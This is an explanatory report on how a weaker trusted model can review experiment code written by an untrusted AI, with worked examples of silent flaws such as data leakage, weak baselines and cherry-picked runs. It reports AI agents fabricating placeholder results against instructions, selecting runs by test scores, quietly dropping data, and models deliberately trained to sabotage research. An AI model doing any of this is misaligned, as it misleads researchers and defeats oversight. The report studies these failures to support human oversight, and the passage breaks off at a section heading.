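# Reviewing machine-learning experiment code from an untrusted AI with a weaker, trusted model

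## The review task and the models involved

Trusted-model review is a safeguard for machine-learning research in which AI systems do much of the work. A capable AI system writes the code for an experiment, runs it and reports a result. A weaker but more trusted system reads the work and assesses whether a defect makes the result misleading. People then examine whatever it flags as suspicious. The need is clearest in safety research, where a laboratory that believes a wrong result about a safety method may then rely on that method.

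The *untrusted model* writes the code. It is a capable system that the reviewers do not assume is honest. The *trusted model*, also called the *monitor*, reviews the code. It is a weaker system that its users judge unlikely to deceive them on purpose, although it can still make mistakes. *Experiment code* loads data, trains or prompts models, evaluates them and reports the results. A *flaw* is any defect, deliberate or not, that makes the reported result misleading, so bad style alone is not a flaw.

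### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a research group wants to build a text classifier, in this case a program that sorts messages to a chatbot into harmful and harmless. The group has 10,000 messages that people labeled by hand. It plans to have a language model reword the training messages, then train the classifier on both the originals and the reworded copies. The group describes what the experiment should do in a written *specification*, which an AI agent turns into code.

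The code first splits the data into three sets. The classifier learns from a training set of 8,000 messages, and a validation set of 1,000 is used to choose settings, such as how long to train. The last 1,000 form the test set, which should stay untouched until the end, because a classifier can memorise messages it has seen, and its accuracy on those is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. If information from the evaluation data reaches training, tuning or selection, the experiment has *data leakage*.

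A score for the new method means little alone, so the code also trains a *baseline*, the existing method against which the group compares the new one. Here that is the same classifier without the reworded copies. The metric is accuracy, the share of test messages that the classifier labels correctly. Chance plays a part too: training starts from random numbers and shuffles the data, and a *random seed* is the number that fixes those random choices. The code therefore trains each version with five different seeds and prints a results table (the numbers are invented):

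| Method | Mean accuracy over 5 seeds | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.1% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| With reworded copies | 90.4% | 89.8% | 90.9% |

The new method labels 23 more messages correctly per 1,000 than the baseline, and its worst run beats the baseline's best. A bug could produce the same table, although most readers would conclude from it that the method works. For example, if the code rewords all 10,000 messages before splitting them into training and test sets, near-copies of test messages end up in the training set, and the program still finishes without an error message. An error that lets a program finish and print a plausible but wrong number is a *silent bug*. To find one, somebody has to read the code or the *logs*, which record the commands, runs and intermediate results that led to the table.

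### How much research code AI writes, and how little people read

At some leading laboratories, a reviewer of AI-written code would have a great deal to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By September the share had passed 90%, according to the stock-market filing behind Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Both figures cover the whole codebase, including product code. The closest figure for experiment code is an estimate by Anthropic's leadership, reported by The Decoder, which puts the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included.

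OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Research and infrastructure code was the agents' largest use in January and has grown since, and the number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day.

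Much of this work still goes wrong. In its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. It was 29% for building the environments in which models train and take evaluations, which is close to what experiment code does, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI also found that some seemingly finished assignments contained mistakes that needed substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

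People cannot keep up with AI agents by reading everything they produce. For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs of two AI-run research projects. The team was studying how the agents behaved, so checking a single result should take less time, but no laboratory has even a tenth of that time for each experiment its agents run. Anthropic warned in May that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not review code as fast as Claude writes it. By autumn, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company had found that its agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

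In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic set out to track three things, including how well people can oversee agents. In August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated system that reviews their activity afterwards flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per thousand. Together the figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which at most about one in a million reaches a person through this system. Engineers also read some of their own agents' output, so the true share is higher, though still small. The system also looks for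 dangerous behaviour, not for experiments with wrong results.

### Why a weaker model does the reading

If a machine must do most of the reading, the obvious choice is the most capable model available, which is usually the one that wrote the code. Self-review has some value for catching honest mistakes. In the two projects that AI as Normal Technology examined, the agents' own AI reviews identified many of the problems that expert reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and the experts rejected both papers.

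Self-review fails when the author is dishonest. A model that deliberately put a flaw into an experiment has the same reason to approve the experiment afterwards. Having a fresh copy of the model do the review does not solve this, since the copy comes from the same training and probably has the same aims. It may also repeat the author's honest misunderstandings.

A weaker model is used as the reviewer because it is probably less able to deceive people. To approve a bad experiment on purpose, it would have to want something that the bad result serves, recognise the opportunity, write a convincing approval, and have behaved well in every test its developers ran beforehand. That takes planning and a good understanding of its own situation. A model that is poor at both will probably make a visible mistake, and if it is an older model, people have had longer to notice. Weak models may still have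 bad aims, but they would struggle to hide them. The pairing of a weak trusted reviewer with a strong untrusted author comes from AI control, a field that tests safeguards on the assumption that the stronger model may work against them. Cost is another reason to use a small model. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) notes that monitors are often small "for cost or trust reasons".

This is an argument about capability, not a measurement, so developers also audit their models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an audit can find. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and added two benign versions. A researcher who did not know which was which then sorted them with the help of an automated auditing agent, and got all five right within two hours.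 The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded damning transcripts from the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured them.

The saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing, so passing this kind of audit is good evidence only against open sabotage. A model's weakness helps fill this gap, because it is a reason to think that a model with a clean record isn't just hiding its sabotage. A model trusted on these grounds can still be inaccurate. One of the benign versions gave a clearly false and misleading report when the audit had it act as a monitor.

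The monitor may understand the code less well than the model that wrote it. A monitor that could not have written the classifier code may miss why the order of two steps matters, or may object to a sound technique that it has not seen before. Checking is still often easier than inventing, because the monitor can see test messages enter the training set without having to come up with the rewording method. How far that advantage extends has to be tested. In Kezendirane's experiments, the monitor that was better at the task was also better at judging other agents' attempts at it.

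### From submission to flag

The monitor receives the task description (ideally the full specification), the code, the logs and the reported result, and returns a suspicion score with its reasons. For the classifier, it might return 0.8, explain that the script rewords the messages before splitting them, and name the lines where this happens. A person can then go straight to those lines, swap the two steps, rerun the experiment and check whether the gain remains, so the reasons save as much work as the score does. In that study, Kezendirane required monitors to give a score from 0 to 1, a category, the log entries that supported the verdict, and an explanation. The score ranks experiments by suspicion and is not a probability, so 0.8 means only that the monitor rated this experiment more suspicious than one it gave 0.5.

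A person reviews experiments that score above a chosen threshold. The rest pass, usually without a human reading them, so a flaw the monitor misses is likely to end up in the group's conclusions.

OpenAI used a similar sequence when it checked SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks for measuring AI models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an automated screen flagged 286 tasks, AI agents examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 tasks as broken. Five software developers reviewed the same cases in parallel and identified 249, and the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases. The screen cut the human reading by more than half, but the final human judgments were still open to dispute. OpenAI's agents were not weaker models checking a stronger one's work, and they read benchmark tasks,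 which are shorter and more uniform than experiments.

In ordinary software review, a *unit test* is a small program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A unit test for the classifier's accuracy function might supply four predictions, three of them correct, and expect 0.75. The *test oracle* is the source of the right answer, in this case simple arithmetic. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. For example, a classifier might label any message harmless if it contains a certain odd phrase. A flaw in an experiment needs no trigger and can distort the result on every run.

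### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To find out how good a monitor is, a team gives it experiments whose condition the team already knows. Suppose there are 200, of which 20 are flawed, and the monitor flags 32 (the counts are again invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiments | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound experiments | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

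*Recall* is the share of flawed experiments that the monitor flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound experiments that it flags, here 18 of 180, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged experiments that are flawed, here 14 of 32, or 44%. A person checking the flagged experiments would find nothing wrong with more than half of them, even though the monitor flags only 10% of sound experiments.

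All three numbers change with the threshold, but *AUC* (area under the curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed experiment gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. The 20 flawed and 180 sound experiments make 3,600 pairs of one flawed and one sound experiment. If the flawed one scores higher in 2,880 of these pairs and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.8. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

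### Honest error, score-seeking and sabotage

Flaws come from honest error, score-seeking or sabotage, and any of the three can produce the same line of code. Suppose the classifier script saves several versions of the new method during training and reports the one with the highest accuracy on the test set. This inflates the result, because the script should have used the validation set to choose the version. The agent may have confused two file names, which is an honest error. It may have had instructions to beat the baseline and found that this choice raised the number. That is score-seeking, usually called reward hacking, in which the agent pursues the measured score instead of what the score should measure. Or it may have wanted the group to believe in a method that does not work. That is sabotage, which Treutlein and colleagues describe as deliberately inserting bugs into code or designing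 intentionally flawed experiments.

It is hard to tell from an agent's work alone whether its failures were deliberate. Kezendirane built three example runs of a record-keeping task in which an agent had to match six orders with their deliveries. In the first, the agent tried all six and made ordinary mistakes in three. In the second, it did three and marked all six complete. In the third, it did three and removed the others from the list. Each run displayed a perfect score, although only half the work was right. Even the study's own labels, which came from replaying each action, did not show whether an agent had taken a deliberate shortcut or was confused. Treutlein and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they used a model to search for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, because it also found some in the work of the benign models.

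A review of experiment code can ignore motive at first, because the result is equally wrong in all three cases and the monitor should flag them all. In Kezendirane's best-known comparison, a more capable monitor caught 9 of 14 manipulation attempts and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. The flagged honest failure counts as a false alarm there, but in a review for flaws it would count as a catch if it produced a misleading result.

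Most of the evidence concerns honest error and score-seeking, which occur without researchers inducing them. Kezendirane cites a benchmark by Thaman in which 13 leading models exploited shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases, and describes honest failures as far more common than hacking. Evidence on sabotage comes largely from models that researchers trained or instructed to commit it, like the three in the Anthropic audit. A model that committed sabotage without being trained or instructed to might do it differently.

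## Flaws that change a result without breaking the code

Many flaws that silently distort a result involve only a line or two of code. For each one, a reviewer needs to know what it looks like, in which direction it biases the result, and what signs of it appear in the code or logs.

Whether a flaw makes a result look better or worse depends on the claim. For the message classifier in the previous section, the claim is a gain of 2.3 points over the baseline. A flaw that raises the new method's score or lowers the baseline's makes that gain too large. A flaw that affects both methods equally makes both accuracies wrong but may leave the gain about right.

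### Leakage from the test set

Preparing data often means learning something from it. To turn messages into numbers, the classifier script might count how common each word is and give rare words more weight. These lines do it in the wrong order:

```python
vectorizer.fit(all_messages)             # learns word weights from all 10,000
train, val, test = split(all_messages)   # the test messages have already had a say
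```

The script should split the data first and then fit on `train` alone. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for deciding which operations matter. An operation that handles each row separately, such as lowercasing a message, is harmless before the split. One that combines rows, such as taking a mean or scaling by the largest value, can carry information from the test rows into training. This error raises accuracy, though often only slightly, because training and test data are usually similar.

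Feature selection can do far more damage. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives an example with 50 samples in two classes and 5,000 predictors. The predictors are random numbers unrelated to the classes, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. Using all 50 samples, a researcher picks the 100 predictors that correlate best with the class labels, then estimates the error by cross-validation, which divides the samples into parts and tests on each part after training on the others. The estimated error averages 3%.

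With 50 samples, the correlation between a random predictor and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so about 100 of 5,000 such predictors will have a correlation above 0.33 or below -0.33 by chance. These chance correlations span all 50 samples, including those that cross-validation later holds out for testing. To avoid this, the code has to repeat the selection in each cross-validation round, using only that round's training samples.

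Yang and colleagues get a similar effect from about a dozen lines of code. They generate 200 rows with 10,000 random features and random labels, keep the best 25 features, and only then split the data. The script prints an accuracy of 0.76, when the correct figure is 0.5. Real studies risk the same error when measurements far outnumber cases. Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* warn against selecting features before splitting the data, using the example of predicting a cancer diagnosis from 1,000 gene measurements in 200 people.

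Overlap is a more direct kind of leakage, in which test rows, or near-copies of them, end up in the training set. Rewording the messages before the split, as in the earlier example, has this effect:

```python
messages += [reword(m) for m in messages]   # adds a near-copy of each message
train, val, test = split(messages)          # a copy and its original can part ways
```

The baseline gets 11.9% of the test messages wrong. If a near-copy in the training set always lets the classifier answer correctly, near-copies of about 190 of the 1,000 test messages are enough to produce the whole 2.3-point gain. Only the new method trains on reworded copies, so the baseline gets no such help. A reviewer can look for an identifier shared by each copy and its original, and for a line checking that no identifier appears in both the training and test sets. Oversampling, which adds copies or synthetic variants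 of rows from a rare class, causes the same problem if the code does it before splitting the data.

The third kind of leakage leaves the training set clean and uses the test set too often:

```python
for setting in settings:                      # 20 candidates
    model = train_model(train, setting)
    scores[setting] = accuracy(model, test)   # should be val
print(max(scores.values()))
```

An accuracy measured on 1,000 messages has a sampling error of about one point. If the 20 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best one would score about 1.9 points above its true accuracy. Versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same messages, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the gain in question is only 2.3 points. The mistake is easy to see in a short loop, but in the notebooks that Yang and colleagues flagged for it, two evaluations on the same data were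 an average of 255 lines apart.

Some leaks are in the data itself and occur whatever the order of the code's steps. Suppose each message comes with a column recording whether a moderator deleted it. A classifier that reads this column will look excellent in testing but be useless on new messages, which no moderator has seen yet. Randomly splitting two years of messages can also cause a leak, because the classifier trains on messages written after the ones it has to judge. With language models, the test questions may also have been in the text the model was originally trained on. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, whose experiments are discussed below, consider this almost inevitable for existing public datasets and built an artificial task to avoid it. All these leaks raise the score, and a reviewer can find them only by knowing what the columns mean and where the data came from.

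### Baselines that are too weak

Weak baselines are easy to overlook, since most of the attention goes to the new method. Here is one with a misleading label:

```python
base = train_model(train)                      # default settings
new = train_model(augmented, **search(n=50))   # best of 50 settings
print("Tuned baseline:", accuracy(base, test))
```

The script never tuned the baseline's settings, regardless of the printed label. The measured gain therefore includes the effect of tuning as well as the effect of the reworded copies, which makes it too large. The logs should show a settings search of similar size for both methods.

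Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much poor settings can change a result. They re-examined methods that improve language models at mathematics by mixing supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. The researchers who developed one such method, SRFT, had compared it with a fine-tuned baseline that used a learning rate ten times lower than other groups used and a batch size twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it averaged 48.3, which put SRFT 7.6 points ahead. With the other groups' settings, the baseline averaged 53.8 and the lead shrank to 2.1 points. The original settings were stated openly in the SRFT paper.

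The same team found a bug that had weakened the baselines behind several other papers. A large batch often doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so training software divides it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients (the directions in which to adjust the model) and then makes one update. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can keep part of this work on the ordinary processor to save memory. In that mode the logic was roughly this:

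```python
if micro_step > 0:
    add_to_total(grad)
else:
    start_total(grad)
    copy_to_cpu(grad)    # should run after every micro-batch
```

The update therefore used only the first micro-batch. Training still ran and the model improved, but less than it should have. The fine-tuned baseline averaged 48.3 before Limozin and colleagues fixed this bug and a smaller one, and 54.0 afterward. The new methods ran on different software without the optimizer bug, so the bug lowered only the baseline's scores. When run correctly, the standard recipe of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. The best of the five published rivals had reported 53.2, so the correction reversed the conclusion.

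The bug was in the library, so no reviewer could have found it by reading the experiment's own scripts. But there were other signs of it. The logged gradients were far smaller than a correct implementation gives, and an independent implementation of the same baseline scored 53.8. A baseline that does much worse than other implementations of the same method deserves suspicion, even if every line of the script looks fine.

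A baseline can also come from a different evaluation set-up:

```python
BASELINE = 0.49                                  # copied from another paper
new = evaluate(model, our_prompt, max_tokens=8192)
```

Two results can differ because of their evaluation settings as well as the methods being compared. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on mathematics problems while varying one evaluation setting at a time. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed it by up to 8 points. A tight limit on output length cut answers short and lowered scores. In a safety experiment, a limit like that could make a dangerous capability look absent, so scores that are too low can be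 a concern as well as scores that are too high.

They then re-evaluated published models under the same conditions. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks for its family of models. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the starting model averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, differences well within the noise. DeepScaleR, another model built from the same starting point, averaged 37.0% and improved on other benchmarks too. So some of the published gains were real, but readers could not easily tell which ones from the original papers.

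Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the baselines in seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers with figures from official releases and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers' baselines were far too low. One paper reported a baseline of 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark, where others had measured about 64%. It also reported a gain of 21.4 points from rewarding the model at random. Measured from 64%, the gain would be about 6 points.

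That subtraction may be unfair, though. A reader of the forum version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, pointed out that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, leaving the gain intact. The authors agreed that ideally someone would re-evaluate all the models on one set-up, but as far as they knew the trained models were not public. A mismatched baseline therefore leaves a gain unsupported but doesn't show that it is false, and the reviewer should ask for both models to be run the same way.

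Answer formats are a common source of mismatch. If the evaluation code accepts only "12", it marks "The answer is 12" as wrong. A model that learned the expected format during training then scores higher than the original model even if it solves no more problems. A reviewer can spot this quickly by reading the raw outputs.

### Choosing what to test and which run to report

One line can make a test set easier:

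```python
test = [m for m in test if len(m) < 500]   # drops the long messages
```

Suppose the classifier labels 95% of the 600 short test messages correctly and 78% of the 400 long ones. Its accuracy is 88.2% on the full set but 95% on the short messages, which are all that this line keeps. Filters like this often have an innocent reason, such as saving time or memory. Dropping hard cases raises the accuracy of both methods, but it can increase or decrease the new method's measured gain, depending on which cases the new method helps with. A reviewer can detect the filter by comparing counts, because the specification calls for 1,000 test messages and the log shows 600.

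AI research systems make such changes unprompted. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run a project from idea to finished paper. In 7 of 40 runs of one experiment, the systems either used only part of the assigned dataset or generated their own. Some of the resulting papers did not mention this.

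The choice of benchmark can bias a result in the same way. Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 artificial benchmarks in five tiers of difficulty and asked it to pick four. When the list included the best previous score on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones, the easiest tier made up 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks and mostly picked the first four on the list.

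Random seeds offer another way to choose:

```python
scores = [run(seed) for seed in range(5)]
print(max(scores))       # should be the mean, with the spread
```

The best of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten lies 1.54 above it. How much this raises a reported score depends on how noisy the benchmark is. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one extra correct answer is worth 3.3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs of the 28.7% starting model above. Reporting the best of five runs would raise that model's score by more than 5 points, to about 34%, without any change to the model. The classifier experiment is much less noisy, and comparing the new method's best run with the baseline's mean would raise its gain from 2.3 points to 2.8. In either case, the logs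 contain more runs than the table accounts for.

An AI system that runs many versions of an experiment must decide which to write up, and Luo and colleagues examined whether test scores influence that decision. For each of 20 research projects, they picked five candidate runs whose test scores ranked in the same order as their training and validation scores. They had each system choose the most promising of the five, ten times per project. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the run with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and repeated the choices. A system that selects on validation data, as it should, would choose the same run as before.

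| Share of 200 choices | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best run on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst run on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best run on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst run on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems looked at the test scores when selecting a run, and about half the time The AI Scientist v2 chose the run with the best test score even though it was worst by every other measure. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in a typical paper, because validation and test scores rarely disagree so completely. It does show that the flaw is in the selection step, which had access to the test scores, so the reported number would be too high even if every training script were sound.

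Running many significance tests without correcting for their number can also make a useless method look effective. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. The 46 papers that used significance tests ran a median of 24. If a new method makes no difference and the 24 tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Standard corrections exist, but 18 of the 46 papers did not apply one.

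### Metrics that count the wrong thing

A metric can change its meaning through its denominator. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 80 and is right on 60:

```python
answered = [r for r in results if r.answer is not None]
accuracy = sum(r.correct for r in answered) / len(answered)   # 60/80 = 75%
```

A method that gets 60 of 100 questions right has an accuracy of 60% over all the questions, but a higher accuracy if the code leaves out questions it skipped. Either figure is legitimate if the table makes clear which one it shows. The comparison can mislead when methods skip different numbers of questions. A rival that answers all 100 and gets 65 right is better by the first measure but can be worse by the second, so filtering out skipped questions can change which method ranks higher. Skipped questions include refusals, timeouts and answers that the code could not parse, and a reviewer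 should look for any line that removes them before the division.

Averaging averages is a subtler version of the same error. If a model scores 90% on 100 short questions and 50% on 900 long ones, the mean of the two percentages is 70%, but the model answered only 54% of the questions correctly. The smaller bug that Limozin and colleagues fixed was of this kind. The training code averaged the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) within each small group of examples and then averaged the group results, although some groups contained far more text than others. Fixing this bug alone raised the baseline from 48.3 to 49.1.

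Accuracy also misleads when one class is rare. If only 5% of messages are harmful, a classifier that labels everything harmless is 95% accurate. In the audit by Destefanis and colleagues, 38 of the 97 papers on classifiers reported accuracy, although defective code is almost always the minority class in their data. The remedy is to print a trivial rule's score beside the result, or to use a measure such as AUC, on which random guessing has the same expected score however rare the class is.

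Finally, the code may compute a different metric from the one in the specification. Luo and colleagues gave two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a task with two equally valid metrics and corrupted some of the test labels so that one metric would look worse than the other. Neither system seemed to choose the metric with the better score. When one particular metric came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether its score was higher or lower. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in many runs it reported neither and used something else, such as the training loss. Such a substitution can make the result look better or worse, and a reviewer will catch it only by comparing the metric in the code with the one in the specification.

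### Results with no experiment behind them

The most extreme flaw is a number that no experiment produced. It can look like ordinary error handling:

```python
try:
    scores = run_experiment(config)
except Exception:
    scores = placeholder_scores(config)   # lets the script finish
```

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found this behaviour to be common in an AI agent from early 2025. The benchmark contains 201 open-ended research tasks, and Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for 10 of them. In 8 of the 10, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data. Judging by the logs, when the agent couldn't get past an error or a missing software package, it generated plausible numbers so that the work looked complete. It did so even when its instructions forbade fabricating results.

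Ten tasks is a small sample, and current agents are much more capable, so 80% is a poor estimate of how often this happens now. The failure is still relevant because any agent can run into an error it can't fix. Invented numbers can support any conclusion, but they tend to resemble the result the agent was trying to get. Some of the expert reviewers in the study caught them only because they were implausible. One noticed that random sampling had a score of 0.65, when it should have been close to 0.5. AI judges that could also see the code and logs found more cases. The signs to look for are random-number calls near the results, a fallback branch that returns scores, and training that finished in seconds when it should have taken hours.

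### How common these flaws are without sabotage

Most of the evidence on ordinary errors comes from code written by people, and leakage is the flaw that researchers have counted most carefully. Yang and colleagues ran an automated detector on 107,603 public notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output, and it flagged leakage in 29.6% of them. Repeated use of test data was the most frequent kind (18.5%), followed by preprocessing before the split (12.3%) and overlap between training and test data (6.5%). Beginners wrote many of the notebooks, but the detector also flagged 16.2% of tutorials. The true share is probably higher. In a sample of 100 notebooks that the researchers checked by hand, 40 had at least one leak, and the detector had missed about a third of the leaks. Checking by hand was also difficult, and the researchers had to correct their initial labels for 7 of the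 100 notebooks.

Leakage also affects published science. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a running list of reviews that found leakage in research using machine learning. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest version of the list, from May 2024, is on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page and includes 648 papers in 30 fields. The share of papers affected varies from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to 156 of 171 in one on law. The list is weak evidence of how common leakage is in science as a whole, because it includes only reviews that found some.

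Leakage can overturn a paper's main finding. Several prominent studies had concluded that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. When Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leakage from four of them, the complex models were no longer substantively better. None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers. Peer reviewers and a large readership can also miss leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer study in *Nature* that had gathered more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

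Destefanis and colleagues checked 101 defect-prediction papers for nine issues and found 427 instances, with only one paper free of them. Some of the issues, such as a missing link to the code or a paywall, make a result harder to check without making it wrong. Others are fundamental, such as not testing the models on held-out data at all, which was the case in 24 of the papers.

Data leakage gets most of the attention, partly because it is easy to define. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) used a language model to insert flaws into 1,858 experiment plans taken from published papers and sorted the flaws into eight kinds: confounded comparisons, blocked mechanisms (the experiment removes the conditions under which the method could help), mismatched measurements, unfair comparisons, degenerate comparisons, unmet theoretical prerequisites, circular evaluations and data leakage. Confounded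 comparisons made up 20.5% of the flaws and leakage only 2.8%. These shares don't show how common each flaw is in real experiments, because a model invented the flaws and the researchers then removed the items that other models found easy. Leakage may be rare in the set because models already recognise it well.

The message classifier comparison could be confounded even if the data split is clean. Adding one reworded copy of each message doubles the training set from 8,000 to 16,000. If the script makes the same number of passes over the data for both methods, the new method also gets twice as many training updates, and the extra training might account for the whole gain. No line of the code is wrong, so a reviewer has to notice that the methods differ in both training data and number of updates, and ask for a baseline trained for the same number of updates as the new method.

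## Why research code is harder to check than code with unit tests

A unit test checks code's output against an answer that somebody already knows. This works for parts of an experiment, such as the function that computes accuracy, but not for the experiment's result, because people run experiments to find out things they don't know.

### The test oracle problem

A sorting routine is easy to test. Given 3, 1 and 2, it should return 1, 2 and 3. Even with a million numbers, a tester can check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. No such check exists for the message classifier's result. The group ran the experiment because it didn't know the right figure, so nobody can tell from 90.4% alone whether a correct script would have printed 88.3%.

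In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Her examples included programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know.

The *test oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling right output from wrong for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 694 publications on oracles, the means of making that judgment, and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. In 317 publications, the oracle is a formal specification, which experiments rarely have. In 76, it is implicit, meaning that it detects events, such as crashes, that are wrong in almost any program, so it misses silent bugs, which by definition cause no such event.

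Another 245 publications derive the oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between two outputs. For the classifier, shuffling the order of the test messages should not change the accuracy, so a script whose accuracy changes has a bug. This is only a partial oracle, because a script can pass the check and still leak test messages into training. The last 56 publications cover cases with no automatic oracle, where a person has to judge the output using informal knowledge of what the program is for and what results are normal.

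A trusted monitor takes over that person's job and can make the same two mistakes, passing a flawed experiment or flagging a correct one. Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) point out in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* that a wrong prediction doesn't show that the training code has a bug, because correctly trained models make mistakes too. Overall accuracy doesn't show it either, since nobody knows what accuracy a bug-free program would have reached on the same problem.

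### A leaky function that passes its tests

Suppose rewording messages is slow, so the group has a language model reword all 10,000 once and stores the copies in a file. The agent then writes this function to build the three datasets:

```python
def prepare(messages, copies, seed):
    train, val, test = split(messages, seed)    # 8,000 / 1,000 / 1,000
    extra = sample(copies, len(train), seed)    # 8,000 of the 10,000 copies
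    return train + extra, val, test
```

A careful programmer might test it like this:

```python
train, val, test = prepare(messages, copies, seed=0)
assert (len(train), len(val), len(test)) == (16000, 1000, 1000)
assert not set(train) & set(test)               # no message in both sets
assert all(m.label in LABELS for m in train)    # every label is valid
assert prepare(messages, copies, seed=0) == (train, val, test)   # repeatable
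```

All four tests pass. The sizes are right, the test set contains only original messages, and no message is in both sets, because a reworded copy differs from its original. But the function draws its copies from the whole file, which includes copies of the test messages. On average, 800 of the 1,000 test messages will have a reworded copy in the training set. As the previous section showed, about 190 such messages could be enough to produce the entire gain.

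One more test would catch the error, by checking that no copy in the training set comes from a message in the test set. To write it, the programmer has to realise that a copy of a test message counts as a test message, which follows from the purpose of a test set but isn't stated in the function. A programmer who had realised this would probably have written the function correctly. Unit tests mostly check for mistakes their author had in mind, so they often miss errors caused by the author's own misunderstanding.

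### Loose specifications and defensible choices

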